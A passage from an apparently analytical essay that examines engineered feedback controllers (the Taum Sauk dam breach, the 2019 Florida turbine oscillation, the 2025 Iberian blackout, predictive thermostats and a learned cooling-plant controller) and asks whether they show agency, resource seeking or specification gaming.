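Incorrect readings also led to the failure of the Taum Sauk upper reservoir in Missouri on 14 December 2005. The hydroelectric plant pumped water up to this mountaintop reservoir and later released it to generate power. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, found that the pipes holding the water-level sensors had come loose, which let the sensors rise and read about four feet too low. The control program shut off one pump automatically at 4:39 a.m., and the other kept running. An operator stopped it at 5:15, when the displayed level was just below the automatic cut-off, but water was already flowing over the wall. Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps earlier, but the program required both to be wet for a full minute, and the higher one sat above the lowest parts of the wall. The reservoir emptied in about 25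 minutes through a gap some 720 feet wide at the top. The flood destroyed most of a state park and injured five people, according to *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History*.

The Taum Sauk sensors still tracked the water level, but with a large offset, while the regulators in Lawrence had lost all connection to the pressure they were supposed to control. Taum Sauk also had a human operator who could plan ahead and understood what a reservoir was for. But the operator was working from the same wrong number as the control program and stopped the pump too late. Staff had noticed in October that the sensor pipes had moved, and they lowered the automatic cut-off by two feet to compensate. The ability to reason about goals gave little protection without a correct measurement. Faulty inputs can mislead power plant controls in much the same way.

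The remedies were also similar. The sensing lines needed to be moved to the live main, and the level sensors needed to be firmly anchored and regularly checked against the actual water level. Hendron and colleagues also concluded that a spillway able to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure. Like a relief valve, a spillway works without the controller's readings. None of these remedies makes the controller less like an agent, because neither accident came from agency. A regulator is the same kind of device as a thermostat, so a thermostat must be harmless in large part because of what it is connected to.

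Each Winthrop Avenue regulator sensed one pressure and moved one valve, with no planning horizon and no model of the network. After the crew cut the connection, its setpoint was no longer tied to the pressure in the live main, and fires and explosions resulted.

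## Generator controls in the 2019 American oscillation and the 2025 Iberian blackout

A power grid links thousands of feedback controllers, and each one's actions change what the others measure. In January 2019 a faulty turbine control in Florida made power flows swing as far away as New England. In April 2025 a chain of automatic disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. No program in either event chose its actions for their effect on the whole grid, so the two events help show how much harm fixed rules can do without a planner.

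### How a grid holds its frequency and voltage

The generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the power stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A governor at a power station measures the drop and lets in more steam or water. Governors are mostly proportional controllers, so they leave a small lasting error, as the proportional controller did in the heated room. A slower program called automatic generation control removes the error by changing the power stations' setpoints, which makes it a supervisory controller.

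Voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in every cycle between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of other equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A conventional generator usually has a voltage regulator, a feedback loop that measures the voltage and adjusts the generator's reactive power in response.

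ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the Iberian investigation's first findings, distinguishes automatic from manual voltage control. Generators, STATCOMs (electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power) and the converter stations on direct-current lines respond automatically. Operators manually switch lines, adjust transformers and connect shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power).

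Protection relays are separate from all of these. A relay disconnects a piece of equipment when a reading crosses a fixed limit, whether or not the grid needs that equipment.

### The Florida turbine

The American oscillation began at about 3:45 a.m. Florida time on 11 January 2019, at a gas-fired plant with one steam turbine. The main account is *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The report traces the oscillation to a bad connection in a cabinet that held a voltage-measuring transformer.

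If a generator suddenly loses its electrical load, the steam can drive the turbine dangerously fast. The plant therefore had a control that compared the power of the incoming steam with the electrical output and closed a set of valves when the two differed by more than 20%. Because the voltage reading on one phase was missing, the calculated output was far below the real one, and the control shut the valves. Both quantities then fell towards zero and the imbalance disappeared. After a timer ran out, the valves reopened, the power climbed, and the faulty measurement produced the same imbalance again.

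Each cycle took about four seconds (0.25 Hz), so the valves went through roughly 270 cycles in 18 minutes while the turbine's output swung by about 200 megawatts (MW). The control's action removed the measured error every time and the reset brought it back, whereas in Lawrence nothing the regulators did had reduced their error.

For redundancy, three instruments reported the plant's electrical output, and the plant's computer required two of the three to match. But all three took their voltage from the same measuring transformer, so they gave the same wrong reading. The protection relays used a different transformer and detected nothing unusual.

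The disturbance spread because distant regions of a large grid naturally swing against each other at particular frequencies. One of these frequencies in the Eastern Interconnection is 0.24 to 0.25 Hz, and Florida takes a strong part in that oscillation. The turbine was pushing the grid at almost exactly this frequency, at which the grid swings most easily. According to NERC, strong resonance also requires a natural oscillation that dies away slowly, and this one died away quickly. Even so, power swings of about 50 MW reached New England. The oscillation appears to have gained energy until the turbine stopped, although the turbine's own swings stayed the same size, and NERC could not explain the growth.

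Generators elsewhere began to oscillate in response to changes in their own frequency and voltage readings. Some operators took units off automatic generation control, which did not help. The hotline between regional control centres was out of order, so the centres telephoned each other one at a time and passed on some wrong information. Several were considering shutting down larger units when the oscillation began to subside. The centres did not confirm its source until hours later.

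The plant's operators could see the valves opening and closing, but not the alarm that would have shown why. After they failed to find the cause or regain control, the superintendent shut the turbine down, which ended the 2019 oscillation.

NERC recommended that turbine controls not depend on a single measurement and that designers consider shutting a unit down after a short time if such an alarm persists. It also advised against reset timers between 1.25 and 10 seconds, because they can match the periods of a grid's natural oscillations. With a much longer timer, the bad connection would still have made the turbine stop and start, but it would have been less likely to make the whole interconnection oscillate.

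### How the voltage rose in Spain

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the Iberian blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first that overvoltage had caused. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the sequence the panel established:

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
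|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, from converter equipment in southern Spain |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz between large regions of the European grid |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Output of large renewable plants in Spain falls by about 500 MW; voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
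| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The grid stayed up through the oscillations, but the response to them weakened it. Following a common protocol, Spanish and French operators switched on extra lines, reduced Spain's exports and set the direct-current link to carry a fixed amount of power. These steps damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power whenever it is live and absorbs some when it carries a heavy current, so connecting more lines and loading them less both raise the voltage.

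The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest would have required an operator's decision and some processing time.

A post on the blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces the panel's comparison of the day's events with Europe's incident scale. The oscillations met none of the scale's criteria for an incident. The overvoltage did not count as a voltage violation in Spain either, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

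### Fixed power factor and the cascade

Spanish rules at the time had renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output. For a plant that absorbs reactive power $Q$ while producing $P$,

$$Q = P\,\tan(\arccos \mathrm{pf}),$$

where pf is the power factor. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work through the case of a power factor of 0.98, at which $Q$ is about a fifth of $P$. When output fell by 500 MW in the minute after 12:32, about 100 megavars of absorption went with it (a megavar is the unit of reactive power). The voltage was already rising, and these plants were absorbing less because their formula did not include voltage.

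The Granada transformer disconnected next, while carrying 355 MW from the plants behind it, which were absorbing 165 megavars. The voltage on its 400-kilovolt (kV) side was 417.9 kV, within even Portugal's stricter 420 kV limit, so an operator who checked only the 400 kV grid would have found nothing wrong there. But the relay that disconnected the transformer measured the voltage on its other side, as Modern Power Systems reports, where it had crossed the relay's limit.

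Each disconnection removed more absorption, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and set off their relays. Suppose each lost plant raises the voltage at the others by 3 kV, and three neighbours are 2, 5 and 10 kV below their limits. When a fourth plant disconnects, the first neighbour disconnects too. The rise is now 6 kV, so the second disconnects. This brings the rise to 9 kV, and the third stays connected. If fast voltage control had halved each rise to 1.5 kV, no neighbour would have disconnected. Whether a cascade starts depends on the spacing of the limits and the speed of the other controls, neither of which is a property of any single relay.

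Spain's rules left little margin between normal operating voltages and the voltages at which generators could disconnect. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on the generators' age.

Automatic load shedding then contributed to the rising voltage. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and the defence plans cut off pumps and customers. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but taking load off the lines also raises the voltage. The panel found that the shedding worked as designed and could not stop the collapse. Its simulations also indicated that more spinning mass on the grid, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

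Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, all of the mainland demand in both countries, according to Digital Substation. Portugal's grid was fully restored soon after midnight, and Spain's transmission system at about 4 a.m.

### Disputes over the cause

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Liability was outside the remit of the panel that wrote the report. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, but it also included members from Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, and the CNMC, which regulates it.

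Spain's large electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of their association said Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional machines that turn in step with the grid, and had not acted on repeated warnings about voltage control. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica found a substitute for the night, but after security assessments on the morning of the 28th, it concluded that it did not need one for the rest of the day.

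The panel also found that several large conventional units supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, which is the minimum under the CNMC's reading of the rule. Missing the target carried no financial penalty. Industry associations defended renewable companies in a statement published by Strategic Energy Europe, saying that the law had not allowed renewable plants to take part in voltage control.

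The legal proceedings are still open. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica for coordination failures and warned that the procedure for restoring power had never been fully tested. By early December the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines. *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (Qué!, 2026) describes these as fines for minor infringements, capped at €600,000. Only three cases allege very serious infringements, and *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (El Español, 2026) names Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola among the three.

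Spain had already revised its operating procedure in June 2025 so that renewable plants could help to control voltage. The panel's 22 recommendations go further and include replacing fixed power factor with active voltage control wherever possible, switching shunt reactors automatically, and keeping the Spanish grid between 380 and 420 kV. The first two measures would add feedback loops to a grid that had too few fast ones.

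### Harm from coupling

The harm in Iberia came mostly from the way devices affected each other while following their rules. But some overvoltage relays followed settings that broke the grid's rules. The panel found some with limits below those required, and some that acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Investigators also could not check every device. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that owners had no fault records for some early disconnections, so their causes remain unknown.

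Still, stricter compliance would not have removed the coupling between a plant's output and its absorption of reactive power. A plant at fixed power factor was complying with the regulations when its absorption fell along with its output. Ordinary market schedules can cause fast changes in output, and units that respond to prices can cause swings of their own.

Albustami and Taha describe the blackout as a contest between voltage control, a negative feedback loop that pushes high voltage back down, and the cascade, a positive feedback loop in which each disconnection pushes the voltage higher. In the last 38 seconds, manual control was too slow to help, and only the automatic controls on generators, STATCOMs and direct-current links could have limited the rise. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

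Looking ahead would also have helped. Albustami and Taha built a program that uses the present state of a grid to predict whether any of a set of possible next events would push a relay past its limit before the voltage controls respond. In simulations of four standard test grids and one with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the relays' time window. On the four standard grids, it also found reactive-power actions that prevented those disconnections whenever it calculated that such actions were feasible. No grid operator has shown that this works on a live network, and the program would need relay settings that investigators in Spain struggled to obtain. Still, this is a case where planning ahead with a model would make a system safer.

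### Whether the grid behaved like an agent

The best argument for calling a grid an agent is that, in ordinary operation, it reaches the same end by varied means, as Bennett's unity condition requires. When a power station fails, others raise their output and the frequency recovers. If a different station fails, a different set makes up the loss. The description "it keeps the frequency at 50 Hz" also predicts much of the grid's behaviour. No part of the grid needs to plan for this to be true, so someone who calls an ant colony an agent could say the same of a grid.

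That argument is weaker than it looks, because a short rule covers most of the variety. Each governor adds power in proportion to the fall in frequency, so the combined response of many governors is also proportional to the fall. A grid working normally would probably be a borderline case, like the thermostat, in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of devices with agents.

The blackout offers even less evidence of goal-directed agency, although plants in different provinces, rooftop panels and load shedding all pushed the voltage the same way, as if they shared a purpose. Kenton and colleagues test for agency by changing what a system's actions do. Suppose the plants had been supplying reactive power when they disconnected. Each loss would then have lowered the voltage nearby, and the same relays with the same settings would have tended to stop the cascade. A system trying to black out Spain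 would have looked for another method. The Florida turbine control fails the test more plainly, since it repeated one cycle for 18 minutes. Neither event involved resource seeking, since the Iberian plants lost output and the Florida turbine gained nothing from its swings.

The grid looks more like an agent if its operators count as part of it. They chose measures that they expected to reduce the oscillations, and the measures worked but also raised the voltage. The wider system, which includes regulators, also adapted over a year, as the new Spanish rule on renewables shows. In the final minute and a half before the blackout, though, people could do almost nothing, and the grid was just a collection of devices.

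Coupling is therefore a separate hazard from agency, and in one respect it is harder to deal with. The Florida oscillation ended when somebody switched off one machine. No single shutdown would have stopped the cascade in Spain, which spread because plants were switching off.

The Florida control sensed steam power and a faulty estimate of electrical output, and it moved one set of valves. It did not plan ahead or use a learned model. Its rule did not account for the grid's natural oscillation frequency, and observers recorded the resulting swings across the eastern United States. The Iberian relays and fixed-power-factor plants each sensed local quantities and changed only their own connection or output. They did not plan ahead or learn either, and their rules did not account for the observed effect on voltage at other plants.

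## Thermostats and predictive controllers that heat or cool buildings ahead of need

A building holds heat for a while, so a controller can warm or cool it ahead of need. Utilities use this to move electricity demand out of peak hours, and owners use it to buy power when it is cheap. Some of these controllers follow a timetable written by a person, while others predict the coming day's conditions and calculate when to run the equipment. Both kinds may start the air conditioning at three to prepare for a hot spell at four. Comparing them helps show what a planning horizon adds to a feedback loop.

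### Morning peaks from shared schedules

A smart thermostat connects to the internet and follows a programmable schedule. Many schedules lower the heating setpoint at night (a setback) and raise it before people wake. This saves energy in a single house, but when thermostats in thousands of houses raise the setpoint at the same hour, their heating systems all run hard at once.

Lee and Zhang of Cornell University measured the effect in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), using records from 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat maker ecobee who had agreed to share their data. Demand jumped at about 6:05 a.m., an hour before daylight, according to Rives's *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds* (2022). Utility Dive reports that the average morning peak was 40% higher than in earlier estimates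 of heating demand, which had left out automated setbacks.

Lee and Zhang observed the heating pattern but projected the strain on the grid. Zhang told Utility Dive that the strain wasn't yet a problem, because few homes had heat pumps. Heat pumps that start at exactly the same moment can overload a local network, he said, but a random delay fixes this, as it does in Cornell's graduate housing. The delay doesn't remove the broader peak, which occurs because people want warm houses at about the same time, before solar panels produce anything. To reduce that peak, Zhang recommended much better insulation.

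Many homes follow the same heating schedule partly because they keep the thermostat's factory settings. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied 1,263 Californian households from 2017 to 2025 and classified 63.4% as using only the manufacturer's default schedules. Yet these homes hardly cooled overnight, probably because the buildings held their heat. Their median temperature was about 72 °F (22 °C) on the "home" schedule and 70 °F (21 °C) on the "sleep" schedule. Homes that barely cool need little reheating, so the peak seen in New York may not occur in mild climates.

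Central control can also synchronise equipment. Under ripple control, a utility switches groups of appliances on and off with a signal sent over the power lines. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) describes a pilot of a more flexible scheme for heat pumps and water heaters. Winter peaks under this scheme were 2 to 5 kW lower than under ripple control but no lower than without any control, which implies that ripple control had been raising them.

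### Rebound after demand-response events

In demand response, customers let a utility reduce their electricity use when demand is high. On a hot afternoon, the utility raises the cooling setpoint by a few degrees, the air conditioners stop, and the houses slowly warm. When the utility restores the setpoint, every thermostat measures a large error. Ordinary feedback alone then makes the air conditioners run harder than usual, which utilities call snapback or rebound.

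The best measurements come from a randomised trial in Ontario, which the province's grid operator, IESO, published in its *PY2024 2021 2024 CDM Framework Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report*. The consultancy Cadmus randomly split participating households into two groups and alternated which group took part each month. During the three-hour events of summer 2024, each thermostat reduced demand by an average of 0.590 kW. In the first hour afterwards, demand was 0.173 kW higher than it would otherwise have been.

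The programme also cooled homes before each event, which caused a larger increase of 0.546 kW per thermostat in the preceding hour. Across the roughly 139,000 thermostats in an average event, that would come to about 76 MW of extra demand, compared with a reduction of 82 MW. Each home used about 1.8 kWh less during the event and about 0.7 kWh more in the hours on either side. Shifting demand this way is worthwhile if the grid has power to spare at three o'clock and is short of it at four. But the consequences grow with enrolment, which had reached about 280,000 thermostats by the end of 2025, according to IESO's *2025 Year in Review*.

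The rebound can last longer with heating. *The Proof of the Pudding is in the Heating* (Rigaux) reports a field experiment in which interrupting a heat pump saved 3.5 kWh, but the pump then used an extra 2.5 kWh over the next 16 hours. That is most of the energy saved, but the extra load averages only about 0.16 kW, so it need not create a sharp peak.

Designers who measure how much load homes cut can also change how that cut is spread over time. Sacramento's utility staggered its signals so that some homes began cutting their load later than others. In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty compared four-hour events in 2024 with and without staggering. Without it, the average cut per home ranged from 1.32 kW in the best hour to 0.34 kW in the worst, as houses reached their new setpoints and some residents overrode the change. With staggering, the hourly average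 ranged only from 0.66 to 0.48 kW, but the average over the whole event was lower, at 0.54 kW instead of 0.70 kW.

In the simulations in *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023), the rebound in demand was about as large as the original cut and lasted an hour. The controller's option for avoiding the rebound eliminated it. NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, modelled a simpler remedy for large offices, which is to return the setpoints to normal gradually over two hours.

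Utilities often say that precooling keeps people comfortable and makes them less likely to override an event. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, in *Beyond Automation*, found little support for this when they alternated days with and without precooling at 63 Californian homes in summer 2025. Load fell by 0.77 kW with precooling and 0.60 kW without, while daily energy costs were almost the same, at 97.6% and 97.8% of the baseline. Slightly more people opted out on precooling days, and interviewees noticed the temperature more when a warm period followed a cool one, so they may dislike the swings. The sample was small, and other tests show more clearly that storing heat in a building can help the grid. Kini, Vlachokostas and colleagues (2025), in *Occupant-Centric Demand Response for Thermostatically-Controlled Home Loads*, cut the power of electric furnaces by 46% to 56% when they preheated the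 house, compared with 25% to 34% when they only limited demand.

In the simplest of these programmes, a person does the planning and the thermostat only follows a changed setpoint. Some consumer products move part of the calculation into software. ecobee (2020) describes a feature that adjusts precooling to each home's thermal profile.

### How a predictive controller plans

Model predictive control moves the whole calculation into the controller. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested it in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, which had a heat pump and electric backup heating. Each hour, their controller looked for the 24-hour plan with the lowest value of

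$$J=w_d\max_k u_k+\Delta t\sum_{k=0}^{23}\left[w_e u_k+w_{c,k+1}\,\bigl|T_{k+1}-T^{*}_{k+1}\bigr|\right].$$

Here $u_k$ is the electric power used for heating in hour $k$, $\Delta t$ is one hour, $T$ is the indoor temperature and $T^{*}$ is the temperature the occupants wanted. The first term charges $0.80 per kilowatt of the day's highest demand, and the second charges $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The third prices discomfort in dollars per degree per hour.

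That last price has no market value, so the controller recalculated it every 12 hours. It chose the lowest price at which a standard comfort formula predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied, then multiplied that price by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. The low night price let the controller heat the house before 6 a.m., when the target rose from 18 to 20 °C.

To predict the temperature, the controller used a simple equation:

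$$C\,\dot{T}=H_{\text{equipment}}+H_{\text{gains}}+\frac{1}{R_m}\,(T_m-T)+\frac{1}{R_o}\,(T_o-T).$$

The left side is the heat needed to warm the house at the rate $\dot{T}$. The terms on the right are heat from the equipment, heat from sunlight and people, heat from the walls and other heavy materials at temperature $T_m$, and heat from outdoors at temperature $T_o$. $R_m$ and $R_o$ are the resistances to the last two flows. Engineers chose this form and fitted its numbers to a month of the house's records, so the model is partly learned. With the fitted values, an extra degree of warmth indoors fades by about a fifth in an hour as heat flows into the heavy materials and outdoors.

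The constraints make every planned temperature follow from this equation and keep the heat pump and backup heater within their power limits. The controller carries out only the first hour of each plan, then solves the problem again with a new temperature reading and new weather forecasts. Engineers call this a receding horizon because the end of the plan moves forward with the clock. Replanning in this way is a form of feedback, since the controller can use each new measurement to correct earlier errors.

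In a simulated 36-zone building in Beijing, the controller in *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Energy and Comfort Optimization in Large Buildings* (2026) planned three hours ahead and began cooling before the occupants arrived at 10 a.m. It also gave up some comfort when electricity was expensive. Both behaviors followed from the objective it optimized, so the method doesn't require a separate rule for starting early.

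### A month of each controller in an Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning controller, which uses data to train a decision rule to maximise a numerical reward over time. It planned over the same 24 hours with a similar equation, and differed mainly in refitting its model and the weights in its objective every midnight, while the predictive controller kept its fitted model. Both could change only the thermostat's setpoint, in steps of half a degree, so both were supervisory controllers.

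The comparison used 65 days of ordinary operation, 23 days of predictive control in 2023 and 23 days of the learning controller in 2025:

| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive controller | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
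| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The first row includes savings from letting the house get colder, which the second row excludes. Lower temperatures therefore account for a good part of the savings, and for more than half of the learning controller's. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the predictive controller's 18.1% saving runs from 4.4% to 30.9%, and the trial could not show that either controller saved more than the other.

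The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house got cold and the controller quickly raised the weight on comfort. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the target for that hour. The controller's objective measured departures from the target temperature, which on those days was not what the occupants wanted.

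Learning also pushed the estimate of how much sunlight warmed the house below zero, so the controller planned as if sunshine cooled it. Mulayim and colleagues suggest this happened because the controller never varied the heating to gather better data, and because the power it planned often differed from the power the thermostat used. The controller still saved energy, which shows that a controller can perform well with a model that is wrong in a way nobody intended.

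The nightly refitting makes the learning controller closer to an agent than the predictive controller is by Kenton and colleagues' test, because a lasting change in the heating system could change its rule. This made little difference to the kinds of things the controllers did in this house. Refitting gave the learning controller no new actions, and the most noticeable result was a colder house. The case for using it was mostly that it would save labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take about two days of control work instead of five, on top of four days for instruments and commissioning.

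In a newer trial, occupants directly set how much discomfort to allow. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) measures discomfort in kelvin-hours, each equal to one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. The controller completed three six-day runs in an occupied home in early 2026, and two of them ended close to the chosen budget. The weather differed between runs, so the trial does not allow a fair comparison of energy use.

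### What one hour of foresight changes

An example isolates the effect of the planning horizon. A building needs no cooling in the first hour, when electricity costs €0.10 per kWh. It needs 10 kWh of cooling in each of the next two hours, when electricity costs €0.40 per kWh. Each kilowatt-hour of electricity provides 1 kWh of cooling. The building's mass can store cooling but loses 20% of it in an hour, and can deliver at most 10 kWh one hour after storing it.

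A thermostat waits until the building is warm. It buys 20 kWh at the high price and pays €8.00.

A planner that looks one hour ahead compares buying now with buying later. To deliver 1 kWh in the next hour, it must buy 1/0.8 = 1.25 kWh now, which costs €0.125. That is less than the next hour's price of €0.40, so it buys 12.5 kWh in the cheap hour to cover all of the next hour's need. In the second hour, storing would cost 0.40/0.8 = €0.50 per kWh delivered, so it waits and buys the last 10 kWh when the building needs them. In total, it pays 1.25 + 4.00 = €5.25 for 22.5 kWh.

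The planner cuts costs by about a third but uses 12.5% more energy. If it could not look ahead to the next hour, it would store no cooling, because it would count the cost of storage but not the later savings. Adding lookahead therefore leads the planner to store cooling, even with the same equipment, prices and available actions.

The planner's savings also depend on how accurate its model is. Suppose somebody leaves the windows open and the mass now loses 80% of its stored cooling in an hour. Stored cooling would then cost 0.10/0.2 = €0.50 per kWh delivered, so storing no longer saves money. A planner whose model still has a 20% loss buys 12.5 kWh, gets only 2.5 kWh of cooling from it, and has to buy another 7.5 kWh at the high price. Its total cost is €8.25, more than the thermostat's. A planner that refits the loss rate would stop storing.

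### Whether storing cold counts as resource seeking

Buying the 12.5 kWh fits the definition of resource seeking, though no engineer wrote an instruction to stockpile. The purchase follows from an objective, a model and one hour of foresight. People who worry about goal-directed systems expect resource seeking to arise this way, so it seems wrong to dismiss the example as routine engineering.

With a longer horizon and a larger store, the planner would store more cooling, but only enough to meet the demand it forecasts. If the mass could hold twice as much, a planner with a one-hour horizon would still buy 12.5 kWh. A planner with a two-hour horizon would fill the larger store with 25 kWh, because cooling held for two hours costs only 0.10/0.64 = €0.16 per kWh delivered. It would buy 27 kWh in total for €3.30. Even with unlimited storage, it would stop at about 28 kWh, enough for both hours.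 The stored cooling also fades within hours and can't be used for anything else, whereas a battery that trades electricity can sell its charge.

Changing the prices can test whether the planner has storage as a goal in itself. If electricity costs €0.10 in all three hours, stored energy costs €0.125 per useful kilowatt-hour and energy bought when needed costs €0.10, so the planner stores nothing. A system whose goal was a full store would keep buying. Engineers could run this check on a real building by feeding the controller a day of flat prices with the weather and comfort targets unchanged.

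Heating or cooling a building ahead of need is resource seeking in a narrow, instrumental sense, and the controller does it through means that the building's owners provided. This is good evidence that planning ahead can produce stockpiling, but it is no evidence that a planner would seek resources elsewhere, because this controller has no other way to get them.

### Costs that move to the grid or the next room

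In the example, the highest hourly purchase rises from 10 to 12.5 kWh. If every building on a street had the same planner and the same prices, the street's peak would move to the cheap hour and grow by a quarter. An objective based only on price does not prevent this. The Indiana controller did have a charge for peak demand, but it covered only one house. Planning ahead can reduce a shared peak if the objective counts the whole network's demand. *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage* (2026) reports simulations in which a planner responsible for a whole local network preheated buildings and reduced the 7 a.m. peak by 13% with a quarter of the available load under control, and by 23% with half.

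A controller can also shift heating costs from one part of a building to another. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated five very cold days in a building where a predictive controller ran one quarter of the floor area and an ordinary thermostat ran the rest. The controller let its area get colder and appeared to save $1.83. But heat flowed in from the warmer rooms next door, which raised their heating cost by $1.21, so the whole building saved only $0.62.

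Drawing heat from next door comes closer to taking resources from outside the permitted channel than storing heat does. The controller's equation included this heat flow, but its objective assigned it no cost. This could also become specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In this simulation, the distortion was mostly in how savings were counted, since cooler rooms did save the building some money. But Khabbazi and Kircher show that, with steady prices, the entire apparent saving is false for a room with no outside walls. A controller whose objective included only that room's heating cost would make the room colder and save the building nothing.

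Researchers have rarely checked whether this happens in real buildings, so its frequency is uncertain. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field demonstrations in commercial buildings, of which 46 controlled only part of a building. None of the 46 explicitly allowed for heat from neighbouring rooms when reporting savings. Savings reported for single floors or rooms therefore warrant caution, including those where learned controllers run the cooling. The Indiana trial avoids the problem because its controllers ran a detached house.

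The scheduled thermostats sensed one temperature and switched the heating or cooling on or off. They did no planning themselves and usually had no model, and their setpoints did not account for the shared peaks in demand that researchers observed in New York and Ontario. The Indiana controllers sensed indoor temperature and heating power, and adjusted one setpoint by planning 24 hours ahead with a model fitted to the house. Their objective did not account for the observed effect that people could feel cold at exactly the target temperature.

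## A learned controller in the cooling plants of large buildings

The learning controller in the Indiana house could change one setpoint. DeepMind, Google and the building management system supplier Trane had earlier let a learned program choose a dozen settings at once in the cooling plants of two large facilities. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call the program BCOOLER in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* and describe what it could measure, what it could change and how far ahead it looked.

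A large building's cooling plant chills water and pumps it to coils. Fans blow the building's air across the coils, which cools the air and warms the water. A chiller, essentially a very large refrigerator, moves the heat from the returning water into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release that heat by evaporation. In cold enough weather, the plant can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which engineers call free cooling.

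A rule-based program called the sequence of operations normally determines which machines run and gives each one its setpoints. BCOOLER took over that job and left the feedback loops inside the machines unchanged, so it was a supervisory controller.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, which one of the Indiana controllers also used, the decision rule is called a policy. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, takes an action and gets a reward. The usual objective for a policy $\pi$ is

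$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Nobody labels the right action. The program has to work out from its records which actions tend to lead to good rewards, much as a commuter learns the quicker routes by trying several and noting the times.

In one common method, the program first estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected from taking it and then carrying on as usual. The program then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, producing new records that improve the next round of estimates. BCOOLER went through this cycle once a day on the real plant because the team had no accurate simulator to practise on.

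Each of BCOOLER's steps lasted five minutes, and its reward was minus the energy the plant used in that time. Switching everything off would maximize this reward, so separate limits were needed to keep the buildings cool, and they mattered as much as the reward.

### Fifty readings, twelve settings and 83 limits

Luo and colleagues chose 50 of the plant's 176 measurements, including temperatures, water flows and whether each machine was on. At one facility, BCOOLER's 12 settings included the water temperature for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), the temperature of the cooling towers, the number of towers and pumps in use, the flow and pressure of the water, and the use of free cooling. BCOOLER could change only these 12 settings. It had more kinds of action than any controller in the earlier sections, but all of them adjusted one cooling plant.

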